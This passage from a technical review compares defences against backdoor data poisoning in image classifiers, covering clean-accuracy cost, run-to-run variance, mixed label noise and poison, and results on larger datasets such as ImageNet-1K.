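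Running a defence on unpoisoned data shows most clearly how much accuracy and clean data it loses. HARVEY lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and by up to 1.3 points on traffic signs. BaDLoss would discard 40% of the data even if all of it were clean. In tests with one attack at a time, its clean accuracy averaged 85.05%, compared with 91.89% without a defence.

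A single run can give misleading results. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, repeated a BadNets test ten times on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. They recommend reporting the mean and measures of spread such as the standard deviation and interquartile range.

For backdoors, it is safer to list the result of every run. Suppose a defence has an ASR of 1% in nine runs and 100% in the tenth. The mean is 10.9%, which is not close to the result of any run, and the interquartile range is zero. Only the individual results, or the worst one, show the complete failure.

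### Ordinary label errors mixed with poison

Real datasets contain accidental errors whether or not anyone has attacked them. Yu and colleagues ran one of the few tests that combine such errors with poisoning. They changed 25% of the labels at random, poisoned 10% of the data, and applied seven defences to images, text and audio.

They conclude that label noise helps detection, because average detection accuracy rose from 62.8% to 68.2%. But 90% of the examples were unpoisoned, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate. The increase may only mean that the detectors flagged fewer clean examples.

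Recall was less encouraging for activation clustering, one of the two detectors. It rose for the other, STRIP, which checks how stable a prediction remains when the input is mixed with others. For ABL, the table gives the attack success rate (ASR). All results are for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Activation clustering, recall without / with label errors | STRIP, recall without / with label errors | ABL, ASR without / with label errors |
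|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 45.1% / 33.6% | 55.0% / 84.2% | 0.0% / 1.1% |
| BPP | 43.8% / 29.4% | 63.2% / 71.3% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| SSBA | 45.8% / 29.6% | 9.7% / 11.2% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| WaNet | 44.4% / 27.1% | 98.9% / 99.2% | 1.7% / 15.1% |

Label errors therefore helped one detector, harmed the other, and noticeably weakened ABL against WaNet. The wrong labels hardly changed the undefended networks' clean accuracy, which stayed near 77%, so these networks had probably memorised few of them. The effect of label errors could be larger with longer training.

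The mixture causes a problem for filters that delete a fixed number of examples. If a quarter of the 47,500 unpoisoned labels in the running example are wrong, the dataset contains 11,875 accidental errors as well as 2,500 poisons. If a label audit scores both kinds as equally suspicious and deletes the top 5,000 images, it would remove about 870 poisons and leave 1,630. Ignoring the labels of all 14,375 suspect images would deal with both kinds of error, as long as the pseudo-labels don't bring the backdoor back. Yu and colleagues didn't test DivideMix or any other splitting method, so there is little evidence on how well this works.

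### Larger datasets and current benchmarks

Some defences also work on datasets other than CIFAR-10. On an ImageNet dataset with 540,000 images, PGRL reduced the ASR from 97% to 1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. It increased training time from 15.6 to 17.1 hours. On Tiny-ImageNet, HARVEY kept the ASR below 0.5% against six attacks, with almost no loss of average clean accuracy.

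In the same Tiny-ImageNet tests, DBD had an ASR of 100% for all six attacks. The loss signal was reversed, with poisoned images tending to have lower loss than clean ones. For the five dirty-label attacks, at least 95% of the poisoned images ended up in the clean pool, compared with the 50% expected from a random split. In DBD's original CIFAR-10 tests, the clean pool contained almost no poisoned images, so a filter that works on a dataset with ten classes can do worse than random selection on one with 200.

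Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift combined high clean accuracy (about 66% to 80%) with an attack success rate (ASR) of at most about 1%. Most of the others left the backdoor in place, greatly reduced clean accuracy or didn't finish. But on CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift's clean accuracy averaged only about 12%, and its ASR rose from 8.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 68.3% at 20%.

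Meta-Sift assumes that less than half of each class is poisoned, which could explain the rise in ASR. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a dirty-label attack that poisons 5% of the training set adds 2,500 false examples to the target class's 500 real ones. But the same attack also breaks the assumption on ImageNet-1K, so the good result there remains unexplained. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which probably underestimates some of them but is closer to what a defender can do without known poisoned examples.

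Published evaluations cover only part of the test plan. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025 and found:

- More than 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used ImageNet-1K.
- Most tested between one and five attacks, usually dirty-label attacks with visible triggers.
- Poisoning rates of 1% and 5% were the most common. Only about 5% of papers tested 0.5%.
- About 58% considered an adaptive attacker.
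- Most did not discuss what the defence does to a model trained on unpoisoned data.
- Only about 5% reported running time.

Their own experiments fill several of these gaps by including poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, a clean-label attack and unpoisoned runs. Like most researchers, they tested the attacks separately. In Alex and colleagues' seven-attack test, the best earlier defence on CIFAR-10 still left three attacks almost fully effective.

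Results for image classification may not apply to other data or tasks. In Yu and colleagues' experiments without label errors, ABL reduced the ASR to below 2% for all four image attacks but left it at 93.5% and 99.2% for two audio attacks. Abbasi and colleagues write that defences for classifying whole images don't automatically work for object detection or for segmentation, which labels every pixel.

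The benchmarks also provide little evidence about the original noisy-label methods. Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences, including ABL and Meta-Sift, which borrow ideas from that field, but not co-teaching, DivideMix or Meta-Weight-Net. A developer using one of these three against backdoors would have to run most of the test plan without published results for comparison.
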